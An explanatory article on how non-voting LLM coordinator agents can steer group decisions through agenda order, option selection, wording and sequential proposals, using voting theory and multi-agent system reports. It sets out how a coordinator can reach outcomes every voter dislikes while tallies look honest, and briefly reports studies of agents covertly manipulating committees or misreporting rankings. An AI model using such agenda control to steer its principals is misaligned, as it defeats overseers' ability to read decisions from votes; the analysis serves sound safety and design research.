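# How coordinator agents without a vote can steer group decisions

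## What a coordinator without a vote does, and how its influence is measured

A coordinator is an agent that organises a group's decision without casting a vote. Human committees have long had coordinators, such as the clerk who draws up the agenda, the secretary who writes the minutes, or a chair who has no vote. Software teams now build them out of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. An LLM becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools in a loop until it finishes a task. When several agents work together, one often assigns the work and gathers the results, and engineers call it the orchestrator. Political scientists have asked since at least the 1950s how much the people who arrange a decision can shape it, and the same question now applies to software coordinators.

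Take a company that has a new version of a program ready and must decide what to do with it. Five AI agents review the release, one each for security, performance, code quality, documentation and compliance with company rules. They decide by majority vote, and if there are more than two options they vote on them in pairs. Each of the five is a voter, meaning a person or agent whose choice formally counts. A sixth agent, the coordinator, has no vote. It receives the request, briefs the reviewers and reports the result to the release team. Along the way it makes six kinds of choice:

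1. It chooses the options. The team asked an open question, and the coordinator turns it into a ballot: release to everyone, release to a small share of users first, or hold. Releasing with the riskiest feature switched off is also possible, but nobody can vote for it unless it gets onto the list.
2. It chooses the order, here which two options meet first and which one waits for the winner.
3. It chooses the sub-questions. The reviewers could vote once on the release, or separately on whether the open bugs are serious and whether a later patch could fix them.
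4. It chooses the wording. The same bug can go into the briefing as a "known minor issue" or an "unresolved defect".
5. It chooses the summary. The security reviewer writes four pages and the other reviewers see two lines of them.
6. It chooses when to stop. It can call the vote after one round of comments, or ask for another.

Somebody, however honest, has to make each of these choices, and the final tally (say, three votes to two for release) does not record them.

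Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a similar system in use at the internet infrastructure company. When an engineer proposes a code change, up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine it. A coordinator agent reads their findings, merges apparent duplicates, moves some findings to another category, and drops those it considers speculative, trivial or mistaken. It then approves or blocks the change, following a rubric deliberately biased toward approval. A single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change, but if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, the coordinator revokes any approval the system gave earlier. A change with two warnings could therefore lose its approval, or keep it if the coordinator decides that both reviewers found the same problem.

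Cloudflare's reviewers do not vote. They report to a coordinator that makes the decision, so it has more power than the coordinator in the release example. In the month to 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes, and engineers overrode it to force an approval 288 times. That rate is low (0.6% of proposed changes), but it measures only how often engineers chose to bypass the system, not how often the coordinator dropped warnings about changes it let through.

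### How orchestrators work

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic pattern, in which an orchestrator model analyses a task, plans subtasks, sends each one to a worker model and merges the results. The orchestrator decides how to divide the work for each task, so the programmer does not fix the division in advance. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) describes the process in more detail, as a loop. The orchestrator has a list of the available agents, with the abilities, running cost and tools of each. It sets an intermediate goal, breaks it into subtasks, notes the dependencies between them and assigns each to an agent. Independent subtasks run in parallel. The orchestrator then combines the results and either starts another round or gives a final answer.

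Routing means assigning parts of a task to particular models. In *Uno-Orchestra* (2026), a single model splits the task and routes the parts in one reply, which avoids passing the same context between a planner and a dispatcher. The coordinator in *ProgRouter* (2026) also keeps ledgers, which are running summaries of the goal, the progress so far and what earlier workers produced. The workers act on its instructions. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) criticises designs that put splitting, dispatch and synthesis inside one orchestrator, because they don't explicitly model how subtasks nest and depend on each other. This concentration also matters for influence, because in the release example a single agent picks the sub-questions, decides who answers them, summarises the answers and decides when the discussion ends.

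Developers accept this because it improves results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a lead agent with several subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks. The lead agent plans the search, briefs each subagent, collects the findings and decides whether more research is needed. Subagents in a batch cannot coordinate with one another while they are running, so their findings reach the final answer through the lead agent.

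A diagram of which agent sends messages to which does not show who has authority over each decision, and two systems with the same diagram can assign that authority completely differently. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that designers write the assignment down. Their specification lists the agents, the permitted messages, the timing, the rule for combining outputs, the conditions for stopping and the handling of failures. It also lists who has authority over each class of decision, such as routing a sub-question, accepting an intermediate result or committing to a final answer. For each class, the designer names either one responsible agent or a rule such as a vote.

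In the release, the five reviewers decide only the last step, by majority. A specification of who decides what would have to name the coordinator for the options, the order, the sub-questions, the wording, the summary and the stopping point. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predict a characteristic failure in designs led by an orchestrator, in which the orchestrator becomes a single source of error and its mistakes pass down through the delegated work to places where later checks cannot catch them.

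### Majority preference, the Condorcet winner and the cycle

How much a coordinator can influence the decision depends partly on what the voters want. Option x is majority-preferred to option y if more voters rank x above y than y above x. The Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the option that is majority-preferred to every other option. Suppose that only three of the reviewers have a vote, and that they rank the options as follows.

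| Reviewer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Release to all | Release to a few | Hold |
| Security | Release to a few | Hold | Release to all |
| Documentation | Hold | Release to all | Release to a few |

The documentation reviewer ranks releasing to a few last because a staged release puts two versions in use, each needing its own instructions. Performance and documentation prefer releasing to all over releasing to a few, performance and security prefer releasing to a few over holding, and security and documentation prefer holding over releasing to all. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a voting cycle. Whichever option is chosen, two of the three reviewers would prefer a particular alternative, so the procedure has to settle the decision because majority preference does not.

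If the documentation reviewer swaps its last two choices, the cycle disappears. Releasing to a few then beats both rivals by two to one and is the Condorcet winner. A coordinator that only reorders the votes has much less influence over the result, provided that this option is on the ballot and the reviewers' rankings don't change. A coordinator can undermine those conditions by leaving the option out or by using wording and summaries to change the rankings.

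Political scientists came to this subject by asking who really governs. E. E. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, wrote that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", because opponents can rarely agree on what the issues are, and whoever settles that chooses which conflicts take place. He added that an easy way to keep a conflict down is to provide no arena for it. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called the practice of confining decisions to safe issues "nondecision-making", and complained that researchers who studied only actual decisions had missed it. William Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, called the art of manipulating the structure of a choice "heresthetics". His case was the 1787 convention that wrote the US constitution, which voted three times to have the legislature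 elect the president and kept that method in its penultimate draft. But some of the methods under discussion formed a cycle, and opponents kept inventing alternatives until one of them won. Citing a theorem of Richard McKelvey's, Riker added that when a question involves several standards of judgement, there is almost certainly no option that a majority prefers to all others. His manipulators were delegates taking part in the decision, but proposing a new alternative doesn't in itself require having a vote.

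### The coordinator effect

To say how much a particular coordinator matters, one needs a comparison between the decision as it went and the decision as it would have gone otherwise. Call the two outcomes of interest *a* and *b*. The coordinator effect is

$$P(\text{outcome } a \mid \text{coordinator leans to } a) - P(\text{outcome } a \mid \text{coordinator leans to } b)$$

where the voters are the same in both terms. "The same" means the same models with the same instructions, initial preferences and access to evidence. Their votes may of course change, because that is one of the routes by which a coordinator has its effect. The number runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that the leaning made no difference to the result, and a negative number means that it backfired, perhaps because the voters noticed it and compensated.

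Suppose the ballot is down to release or hold. With a coordinator that leans to release, each of the five reviewers votes for release with probability 0.6, independently of the others. With one that leans to hold, the probability is 0.4. Release needs at least three votes, so in the first case its chance of winning is

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.683$$

and in the second case, by symmetry, about 0.317. The coordinator effect is roughly 0.37. A shift of 20 percentage points in each reviewer has become a shift of 37 points in the decision, because majority voting magnifies small pushes that all go the same way.

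That magnification depends on the reviewers voting independently, which is doubtful for software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same inputs. If all five reviewers always voted alike, the effect would be 0.20. If three of them were certain to vote for release regardless of the briefing, it would be zero, even though the coordinator might still be influencing the other two.

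The definition has a precedent in the study of voting power. Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, define a player's power over a given decision as the sensitivity of the outcome to that player, judged against what would have happened otherwise. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom *power and luck* (2012) discusses, similarly distinguished people who get what they want by changing the outcome from those who are lucky because it would have happened anyway. He compared the outcome with what would happen in the person's absence. This works poorly for coordinators, because without one nobody would have drawn up a ballot, so the formula compares two leanings instead. The 0.37 is therefore the full difference between opposite leanings. Compared with an even-handed coordinator under whom each reviewer is equally likely to vote either way, the effect of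 leaning in either direction is about half that.

Estimating the two probabilities takes many runs. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *InconLens* that the same LLM agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical inputs, so two meetings that end differently don't prove that the coordinator influenced the outcome. With 100 runs for each leaning, the margin of error on the effect in the worked case is about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.37 but not one of 0.05. Reducing the margin to five points could take nearly 800 runs for each leaning.

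The other requirement is to change one thing at a time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising agents on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the same model, tools, prompt template and cap on reply length throughout. Without such controls, a design may do better because its agents had more information. Three of their five predictions about the pattern of errors held up, but the differences between pairs of designs were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They varied the whole structure rather than a coordinator's leaning, so their results don't measure a coordinator's influence. Most of their method would also work for testing a coordinator, but such a test should keep the available evidence the same and let what reaches each voter vary, because deciding what to pass on is one of the powers being tested.

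### Why counting votes misses it

Standard measures of committee power start from the votes. The best known, the Shapley–Shubik index, considers every order in which voters could join a coalition and gives each voter a score equal to the share of orders in which that voter turns the coalition into a majority. For the release, each reviewer scores one fifth and the coordinator scores zero. Riker noted in the 1960s, in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, that the index covers only the power that comes from the right to vote. *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player* makes the related criticism that traditional indices are limited in how well they can model agenda-setting. Napel and Widgrén reserve the term "a priori" for calculations that use only voting weights and the size of the required majority. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, they treat agenda procedures as further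 information that an analyst of a real institution must add.

The record of actual votes doesn't show the coordinator's influence either. A 3–2 result for release looks the same whether the reviewers would have reached it under any coordinator or only under this one, and the record contains no votes on options that never reached the ballot.

It is just as easy to see influence where there is none. Suppose that the reviewers accept every recommendation the coordinator makes. Bachrach and Baratz discuss the parallel case of a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority is likely to pass. All of them become law, and that alone doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. A coordinator with a perfect record may simply be good at predicting the vote. (By their strict definition it has no power in any case, since power requires the threat of a sanction. "Influence" is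 the better word.)

A coordinator can also have a large effect without aims of its own. A self-interested one could use all six choices to get its way, but the coordinators that Anthropic and Cloudflare describe had no such aims, and their choices still mattered. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how subagents behave. In one early version, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Cloudflare's engineers openly wrote the bias toward approval into the rubric, for a practical reason. Reid and colleagues judged in 2025 that most of the risk to organisations from such systems came from agents that were not capable enough, and that deception was a lesser concern for the time being.

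The formula can also miss unintended influence. If a coordinator always omits the option of switching off the risky feature, it does so both when leaning to release and when leaning to hold, so the effect of the omission cancels out. The remedy is a second comparison without any leaning, which keeps the same five reviewers, replaces the coordinator with a different model or a reworded prompt, and measures how often the decision changes.

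## Setting the order of votes

An agenda is the set of options a group votes on and the order in which it votes on them. Whoever chooses the agenda is the agenda setter, which in the release example is the coordinator. Suppose the coordinator controls only the order of the votes and announces it before anyone votes. Suppose also that the reviewers are sincere voters, meaning that in each vote they pick whichever of the two options they prefer, without considering how the result will affect later votes.

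With three options, there are only three possible orders, depending on which option is left to face the winner of the first vote. In the three reviewers' cycle, the orders produce the following results.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against few | All | All against hold | Hold |
| Few against hold | Few | Few against all | Release to all |
| Hold against all | Hold | Hold against few | Release to a few |

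The option left out of the first vote always wins, because it loses to only one rival in the cycle and the first vote eliminates that rival. A coordinator that leans toward holding always gets a hold, and one that leans toward releasing to all always gets that. The coordinator effect is therefore 1, even though every reviewer votes honestly and every tally is correct.

A coordinator can do this on purpose only if it knows the rankings, which it can probably infer if it reads all the reviews before drawing up the agenda. It can also decide the result by accident. For example, if it always took options from the boldest to the most cautious, holding would come last and would win every time this cycle arose.

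If one option is a Condorcet winner, it wins under all three orders because it beats every other option one-on-one. Without a Condorcet winner, a longer list gives the coordinator more room to steer the result. For example, a fourth option could be releasing to a few users a week late, which all three reviewers rank immediately below releasing to a few now. In the first vote, releasing to all beats releasing to a few now. Holding then beats releasing to all, and the late release beats holding by two votes to one. The group ends up with the late release, even though every member prefers releasing to a few now, which was eliminated in the first vote.

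### From a short list to a whole range of plans

Many decisions are about quantities. Suppose the reviewers must set both the share of users who get the release first and the share of tests that engineers rerun beforehand. Each plan is a point on a plane, and each reviewer has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two plans lies closer to it. The documentation reviewer's ideal is 40% of users and 40% of tests, the performance reviewer's is 60% and 40%, and the security reviewer's is 40% and 60%. The current plan is 45% and 45%, and the coordinator puts four alternatives to the vote in turn.

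| Plan (users, tests) | Distance from documentation's ideal | From performance's | From security's | Who prefers it to the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | (starting plan) |
| 54, 54 | 19.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | Performance, security |
| 54, 27 | 19.1 | 14.3 | 35.8 | Documentation, performance |
| 72, 45 | 32.4 | 13.0 | 35.3 | Performance, security |
| 9, 45 | 31.4 | 51.2 | 34.4 | Documentation, security |

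Each plan beats the one before it by two votes to one. But the last plan is much further from every reviewer's ideal than the first, so all three would vote to return to the first plan if that vote were on the agenda.

To find these plans, the coordinator reflects the current plan across the line through two reviewers' ideal points. Both reviewers are as far from the reflection as from the current plan, so a point just short of the reflection is slightly closer to both of them and wins their votes. Three reviewers give three such lines, and by switching between them over successive votes, the coordinator can move the plan further and further from the reviewers' ideal points.

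McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved the general result. The options are all the points of a space with at least two dimensions, voters judge them by distance from their ideal points, and the group decides between two points by majority. If every point loses to some other point, then for any two points $x$ and $y$ there is a finite chain

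$$x = z_0,\; z_1,\; \dots,\; z_k = y$$

in which each $z_{i+1}$ beats $z_i$ in a majority vote. The pair can be any two points at all, so there is also a chain leading back from $y$ to $x$, and a single cycle takes in the whole space.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, dropped the assumption about distance. Voters need only have continuous preferences, with no two voters' preferences coinciding locally. The conclusion is slightly weaker, since the chains link almost any two points. McKelvey noted that a setter could use them to reach even points that everybody finds worse than some alternative. Norman Schofield proved a related theorem in 1978 for differentiable preferences, meaning preferences that change smoothly from point to point. He gave conditions under which a continuous path of policies exists, with each policy further along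 the path beating one earlier on it. (Jeffrey Banks later found mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs and corrected them.)

"Any point can be reached" therefore means that some agenda leads to each point. It doesn't predict that a group left to itself will move away from its current position, and it doesn't limit how many votes reaching a point takes. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what a setter needs in order to use such an agenda. The setter must know everyone's preferences, and voters must act on tiny differences, such as the performance reviewer's gain of 0.6 points in the first vote above. The setter must also be free to propose as many alternatives as it likes, however far apart, and to bring in the existing plan at the start. Finally, voters must be sincere. Those who consider where each vote leads weaken the setter, although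 *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that agendas influence such voters more than earlier theory suggested, once one allows every type of agenda that parliaments commonly use.

### Where the theorem fails, and how far a setter can go

The result holds only when the reviewers disagree on at least two dimensions. If they disagree only on the share of users, and each prefers shares closer to its own ideal, the middle reviewer's ideal beats every other share, because that reviewer and everyone on one side of it form a majority against any share on the other side. As long as the middle reviewer's ideal is on the list, the setter cannot change the outcome by changing the order of votes.

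In two dimensions an unbeaten point can exist, but only by coincidence. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. A point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it, as happens when one voter's ideal is in the middle and the others pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. The plan closer to the centre then wins every vote, so no agenda can move the group outwards. If one voter's ideal shifts slightly out of line, the unbeaten point usually disappears, and McKelvey's cycle then covers the whole space.

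That makes it sound as though a tiny disagreement gives the setter complete control. Feld and colleagues showed that the practical limits loosen gradually. They used the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its radius $r$ measures how far the group is from having an unbeaten point. If the current plan is at distance $d$ from the centre of the yolk, then after $k$ votes the result can be at most

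$$d + 2kr$$

from the centre. In the release example the yolk has a radius of about 5.9 points, so no single vote can take the plan more than 11.7 points further out. With a radius of 1, a setter aiming 30 points out would need about 15 votes even if every step came close to the maximum, and the proposals would have to swing wildly from one side of the space to the other.

Moving inwards is much easier. From any starting plan, a setter needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the centre. A rule against large jumps therefore restrains extreme outcomes much more than moderate ones. In a calculation by Feld and colleagues with a radius of 1 and a maximum jump of 6, the rule makes no difference 2 units from the centre. At 10 units, it cuts the maximum outward movement per vote to less than a third of its usual size, and at 30 units to a tenth.

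Feld and colleagues expected the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion in most groups, and to shrink as the number of voters grows. Committees of AI agents tend to have only a handful of members, so they are probably among the groups where an agenda setter has the most room to steer the result. A simple safeguard is to vote on the status quo last, as parliaments in the British and American tradition normally do. A proposal can then win only if it beats the status quo directly, and the plan to release to 9% of users would have lost that final vote three to nil.

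### The flying club and the laboratory committees

Michael Levine and Charles Plott had a chance to try this on a real decision. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the number and types of aircraft in its fleet. Early discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members held strong and conflicting views about those that remained. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda, and they promoted a particular agenda (Plott and Levine, 1978, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*).

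A meeting cannot vote on a few hundred options two at a time, so the agenda has to sort them into groups that let each vote eliminate many at once. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), the working paper behind their two later articles, Levine and Plott argued that these groupings are a major influence on what a group chooses, and that the influence is regular enough to model mathematically.

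Grouping options lets the setter defeat a Condorcet winner, which changing the order of pairwise votes cannot do. In the example of the three reviewers, if the documentation reviewer's last two choices are swapped, releasing to a few beats both alternatives. The coordinator first asks a reasonable-sounding question, whether the release should be staged. A yes means releasing to a few, while a no leaves releasing to all and holding for a second vote. If each reviewer votes for the side that contains its favourite, only the security reviewer votes yes. This eliminates releasing to a few, and holding then beats releasing to all by two votes to one.

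The result depends on how voters judge a group of options. If the reviewers had voted to avoid their least favourite option, all three would have said yes and releasing to a few would have won. A setter who groups options therefore needs to know more than the voters' rankings, and a model that predicts the result needs assumptions about how voters judge groups.

The club's meeting happened only once, under one agenda, so it could not show by itself how much the agenda had mattered. Levine and Plott used laboratory committees to assess the agenda's effect. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. But they did not yet know the boundaries of that range or the exact principles behind the influence.

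The early experiments severely restricted talk among committee members, and both theory and some related experiments suggested that an agenda would matter less when people could discuss the options. In *Communication and Agenda Influence*, Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) tested this with a design that encouraged discussion, and the agenda was still the predominant factor in the final choice. They were more cautious about real organisations, where applications of the theory pointed the same way but nobody had replicated them.

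These studies are good evidence that an agenda can steer a group that does not notice or resist it. However, they are half a century old and involve people, and the men who shaped the flying club's agenda were also members. The restricted committees may be the better guide to software agents, because subagents such as those in Anthropic's research system cannot talk to one another while they work.

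### How often majorities cycle

The power to pick a winner by ordering pairwise votes requires a cycle, so it matters how common cycles are. Random preferences give a baseline. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, or one in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) extends this to longer lists by dividing them into separate groups of three. With $n$ options, the chance of a cycle somewhere in the list is at least

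$$1 - \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. That is about 44% for 30 options, and it approaches certainty as the list grows. Some of these cycles would lie below a Condorcet winner, however, where they give the setter no power over the result.

Majority cycles are much rarer in real electorates. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 424,000 people rating parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

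Close results are a poor sign of a cycle. Among the Dutch respondents in 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks, the green party, by 376 to 368. Reversing both majorities could have produced a cycle among the three. But only about 50 of the 938 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, the only order that would help reverse both. Barbaro and Kurella explain the general pattern by people's tendency to prefer parties ideologically close to them, which means that few rank the party in the middle last.

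This is consistent with McKelvey's theorem. In 83% of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to describe voters' preferences, which is the setting of the theorem. But McKelvey's agenda setter can pick any points in the space and will pick those that form a cycle, whereas an electorate compares a few existing parties. The survey evidence is therefore reassuring about a coordinator that orders options someone else wrote, but much less so about one that also writes the options. People are recorded as having deliberately created cycles to gain an advantage, and Riker's account of the US constitutional convention shows how useful new alternatives can be.

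No one appears to have published a count of cycles among language-model voters. The data would be easy to collect. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), five agents discussed three designs for a national health system over 20 rounds, and after each turn the program recorded how strongly the speaker favoured each design. Those records would allow a count, but the study used them to test whether a change in the transcript later affects the agents' preferences. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark of 600 elections to test whether a model will misreport its ranking to get a better result. They assign each model its preferences, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often models' own preferences would cycle.

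It is hard to guess how likely cycles are among agents. Copies of one model with similar instructions will often agree, which prevents cycles. But designers also give reviewers different jobs so that they will judge by different standards, which makes cycles possible.

There also appears to be no published experiment in which an AI agent controls the order of votes. One of the nearest is a committee task in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), where five agents rate four candidates for a keynote speech, discuss them for two rounds and rate them again. One agent has a secret connection to the weakest candidate. It can argue and inflate its own ratings, but unlike a non-voting coordinator, it has a vote and no control over the procedure. The claim that an AI coordinator could steer a group by ordering its votes therefore rests on mathematics and on experiments with people.

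### Ranking all the options at once

The main remedy is to replace the sequence of votes with a single ballot on which each reviewer ranks every option. A program then uses the ballots to compare every pair of options. Three options need three comparisons and ten need 45, which takes a computer almost no time. If one option beats each of the others (the Condorcet winner), the program finds it, and the coordinator has no sequence to arrange. Voting rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one also do well on real ballots. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods* covers about 4,000 elections and places such rules among the best performers, along with instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices.

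A cycle still requires another rule to pick the winner. Copeland's method, one of the five in the benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, gives an option one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. In the three reviewers' cycle, every option gets one point, so the winner depends on how the program breaks ties. A coordinator that chooses the tie-breaking order after reading the rankings can therefore still choose the winner. The system's designers should fix that order beforehand or use a random draw that the coordinator cannot repeat. Collecting full rankings also doesn't guarantee that voters report them honestly. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic voting rule under which at least three options can win and no single voter dictates the result will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting its preferences.

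The voting rule also affects how much a coordinator can still steer the result by choosing which options to list. The Borda count gives each option points for its place on each ballot, here two for first, one for second and none for third. Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60% of voters rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. With 100 voters, B wins by 140 points to A's 120. If the coordinator removes C, A wins by 60 votes to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Comparing options in pairs avoids this particular problem, since A beats B whether or not C is listed.

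But no method of counting can compare an option that is missing from the ballot. In the reviewers' cycle, leaving out one option works as well as choosing the order. A coordinator that wants a hold can leave "release to a few" off the ballot, and "hold" then beats "release to all" by two votes to one.

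## Choosing each proposal after seeing the last vote

Sincere voters are easy to lead from one option to the next because they judge each vote by itself. Forward-looking voters work out the final outcome each choice would lead to and vote for the better one, even if that means rejecting the option they prefer of the two on the table. Political scientists long thought that this tightly limited an agenda setter's power. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) showed in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that the limit depends on the setter having to fix its proposals in advance. In their model, the setter has no vote, like a coordinator, and sees the result of each vote before choosing the next proposal.

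The decision starts from a default option. In each round, the setter proposes an alternative, and the voters choose between the two by majority. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect.

Ali and colleagues illustrate this with four options, w, x, y and z, starting from z. In the release, z could mean holding, y releasing with the risky feature switched off, x releasing to a few users, and w releasing to all. Three reviewers vote, and the coordinator, which wants to ship, ranks the options w, x, y, z, with the starting point as its least favourite.

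| Reviewer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | z (hold) | w (all) | x (few) | y (feature off) |
| Security | x (few) | y (feature off) | z (hold) | w (all) |
| Compliance | y (feature off) | z (hold) | w (all) | x (few) |

The reviewers prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x, each by two votes to one. They also prefer z to x and y to w by the same margin. All three reviewers prefer z to w.

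### The same reviewers under three procedures

If the reviewers are sincere, the coordinator proposes y, then x, then w. Each proposal beats the one before it, so the group ends with w. McKelvey's theorem describes this kind of chain.

Now suppose the reviewers look ahead and the coordinator must announce its proposals beforehand. If it announces y, x, w again, the plan fails. The reviewers can see that once x is the default, w will replace it in the last vote. A majority prefers y to w, so they accept y and then refuse to move on to x. The coordinator does better by announcing x first and y second. If the reviewers reject x, y will beat z in the second vote. If they accept x, it will survive the second vote, because x beats y. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and x wins. Documentation votes for x even though it would rather keep z, because z is no longer a possible outcome.

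With a fixed list, x is the best this coordinator can do. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (a 1981 conference paper, published in a journal in 1984), Shepsle and Weingast analysed majority voting when everyone acts strategically and concluded that the way an agenda is built constrains the result. Option a covers option b if a majority prefers a to b and every option that beats a also beats b. A setter with a fixed list can get any option that the starting default does not cover, and no others. Here z covers w, since everyone prefers z to w, and y, the only option that beats z, also beats w. But z does not cover x, because y beats z and loses to x. The setter can therefore reach an option only if it beats the default or beats something that does. In the second case, the option in between serves as a threat, as y does here.

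In the third procedure, the reviewers still look ahead, but the coordinator chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. The game has three rounds and is solved backward from the last one.

No vote follows round three, so the reviewers vote for whichever option they prefer. The coordinator proposes its favourite among the options that can win. If the default is z, only y can beat it, so the result is y. A default of y leads to x, and a default of x leads to w.

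In round two, the reviewers know which outcome each default will lead to in the last round. Suppose z is still the default and the coordinator proposes y. Rejecting y keeps z as the default, which leads to y in the last round, while accepting y leads to x. Documentation and security prefer x to y, so the proposal passes. If the default is already y, the coordinator proposes x. Accepting x leads to w, while rejecting it leads to x. Documentation and compliance prefer w to x, so this proposal also passes.

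In round one the default is z and the coordinator proposes y. If the reviewers reject y, z stays the default in round two and they end with x. If they accept y, they end with w. Documentation and compliance prefer w to x, so they vote yes, and the group ends with w. The table gives the final outcome for every default.

| Default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
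| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

In round one, the documentation reviewer votes to replace its favourite option with its least favourite, and the compliance reviewer does the same in round two. Although each is making the best choice available to it, the group ends with w, which every reviewer likes less than z, the starting option. A coordinator that preferred to hold could keep z by proposing nothing, so the coordinator effect on a full release is 1, as it was with sincere voters in a cycle.

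The reviewers could not rely on an agreement to reject every proposal. In the last round the coordinator would offer y, which security and compliance both prefer to z, so any two reviewers who made this agreement would include at least one who wanted to break it. If the agreement were binding, two reviewers would be enough to keep z. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such voting blocs would weaken a setter.

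The coordinator could also skip the intermediate steps and propose w in round one. Documentation and compliance would accept, because rejecting it would lead to x. The record would then show two of the three reviewers voting to replace a hold (z) with a full release (w), although both prefer the hold. Someone auditing the votes would wrongly conclude that a majority prefers w to z.

Ending the process at the first accepted proposal makes no difference either. The coordinator opens with w, and the reviewers accept it because they know that if they refuse, they will get x next, and that if they refused x, they would get y. Ali and colleagues prove this equivalence for a broad family of procedures. Voting on the status quo last still helps, since w and x would both lose to z and the coordinator could get only y. But that vote must be final, because a coordinator that could reopen the matter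 with y as the new default could then move the group to x and on to w.

### When the setter gets its favourite

The coordinator's strategy in this example is remarkably simple. In every round it proposes what Ali and colleagues call its favourite improvement, which for a default $p$ is

$$\varphi(p) = \arg\max_{q \in M(p)} u(q)$$

where $M(p)$ contains $p$ and every option that beats $p$ by majority, and $u$ is the setter's own utility. In the example $\varphi(z)=y$, $\varphi(y)=x$ and $\varphi(x)=w$. With a finite list of options and no ties in anyone's preferences, the outcome after $T$ rounds is the result of applying $\varphi$ to the starting default $T$ times.

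The setter can therefore act as if each round were the last. The same proposals also succeed with sincere voters, though for different reasons, so the setter need not know whether the voters are sincere as long as they are all of one kind. A software coordinator might be told to get as much of the release out as the reviewers will accept. If it proposed the boldest change likely to pass in each round, it would be following this strategy without having been designed to manipulate anyone.

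Whether the strategy reaches the setter's favourite depends on a property named manipulability. A decision is manipulable if, for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. Theorem 1 of the paper says that, given a finite list $X$ and strict preferences, the setter gets its favourite from every starting default in any game of at least

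$$|X| - 1$$

rounds if and only if the decision is manipulable. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of play in which each player does the best it can from any point onwards and votes as if its own vote were decisive. The bound comes from the fact that each improvement moves the setter up its own ranking. Four options allow at most three such moves, and ten options allow nine.

Manipulability is not guaranteed on a short list that someone else wrote. It requires any Condorcet winner to be the setter's favourite, because no majority would leave that option for another. With three options and three voters who rank them at random, manipulability holds in 37 of 108 cases (about 34%). In 34 of those 37, the setter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. In the other three, or one in 36 of all cases, the setter can impose something the majority would not otherwise choose. Since Barbaro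 and Kurella found that real electorates almost always have a Condorcet winner, the theorem is of little concern for short, fixed lists.

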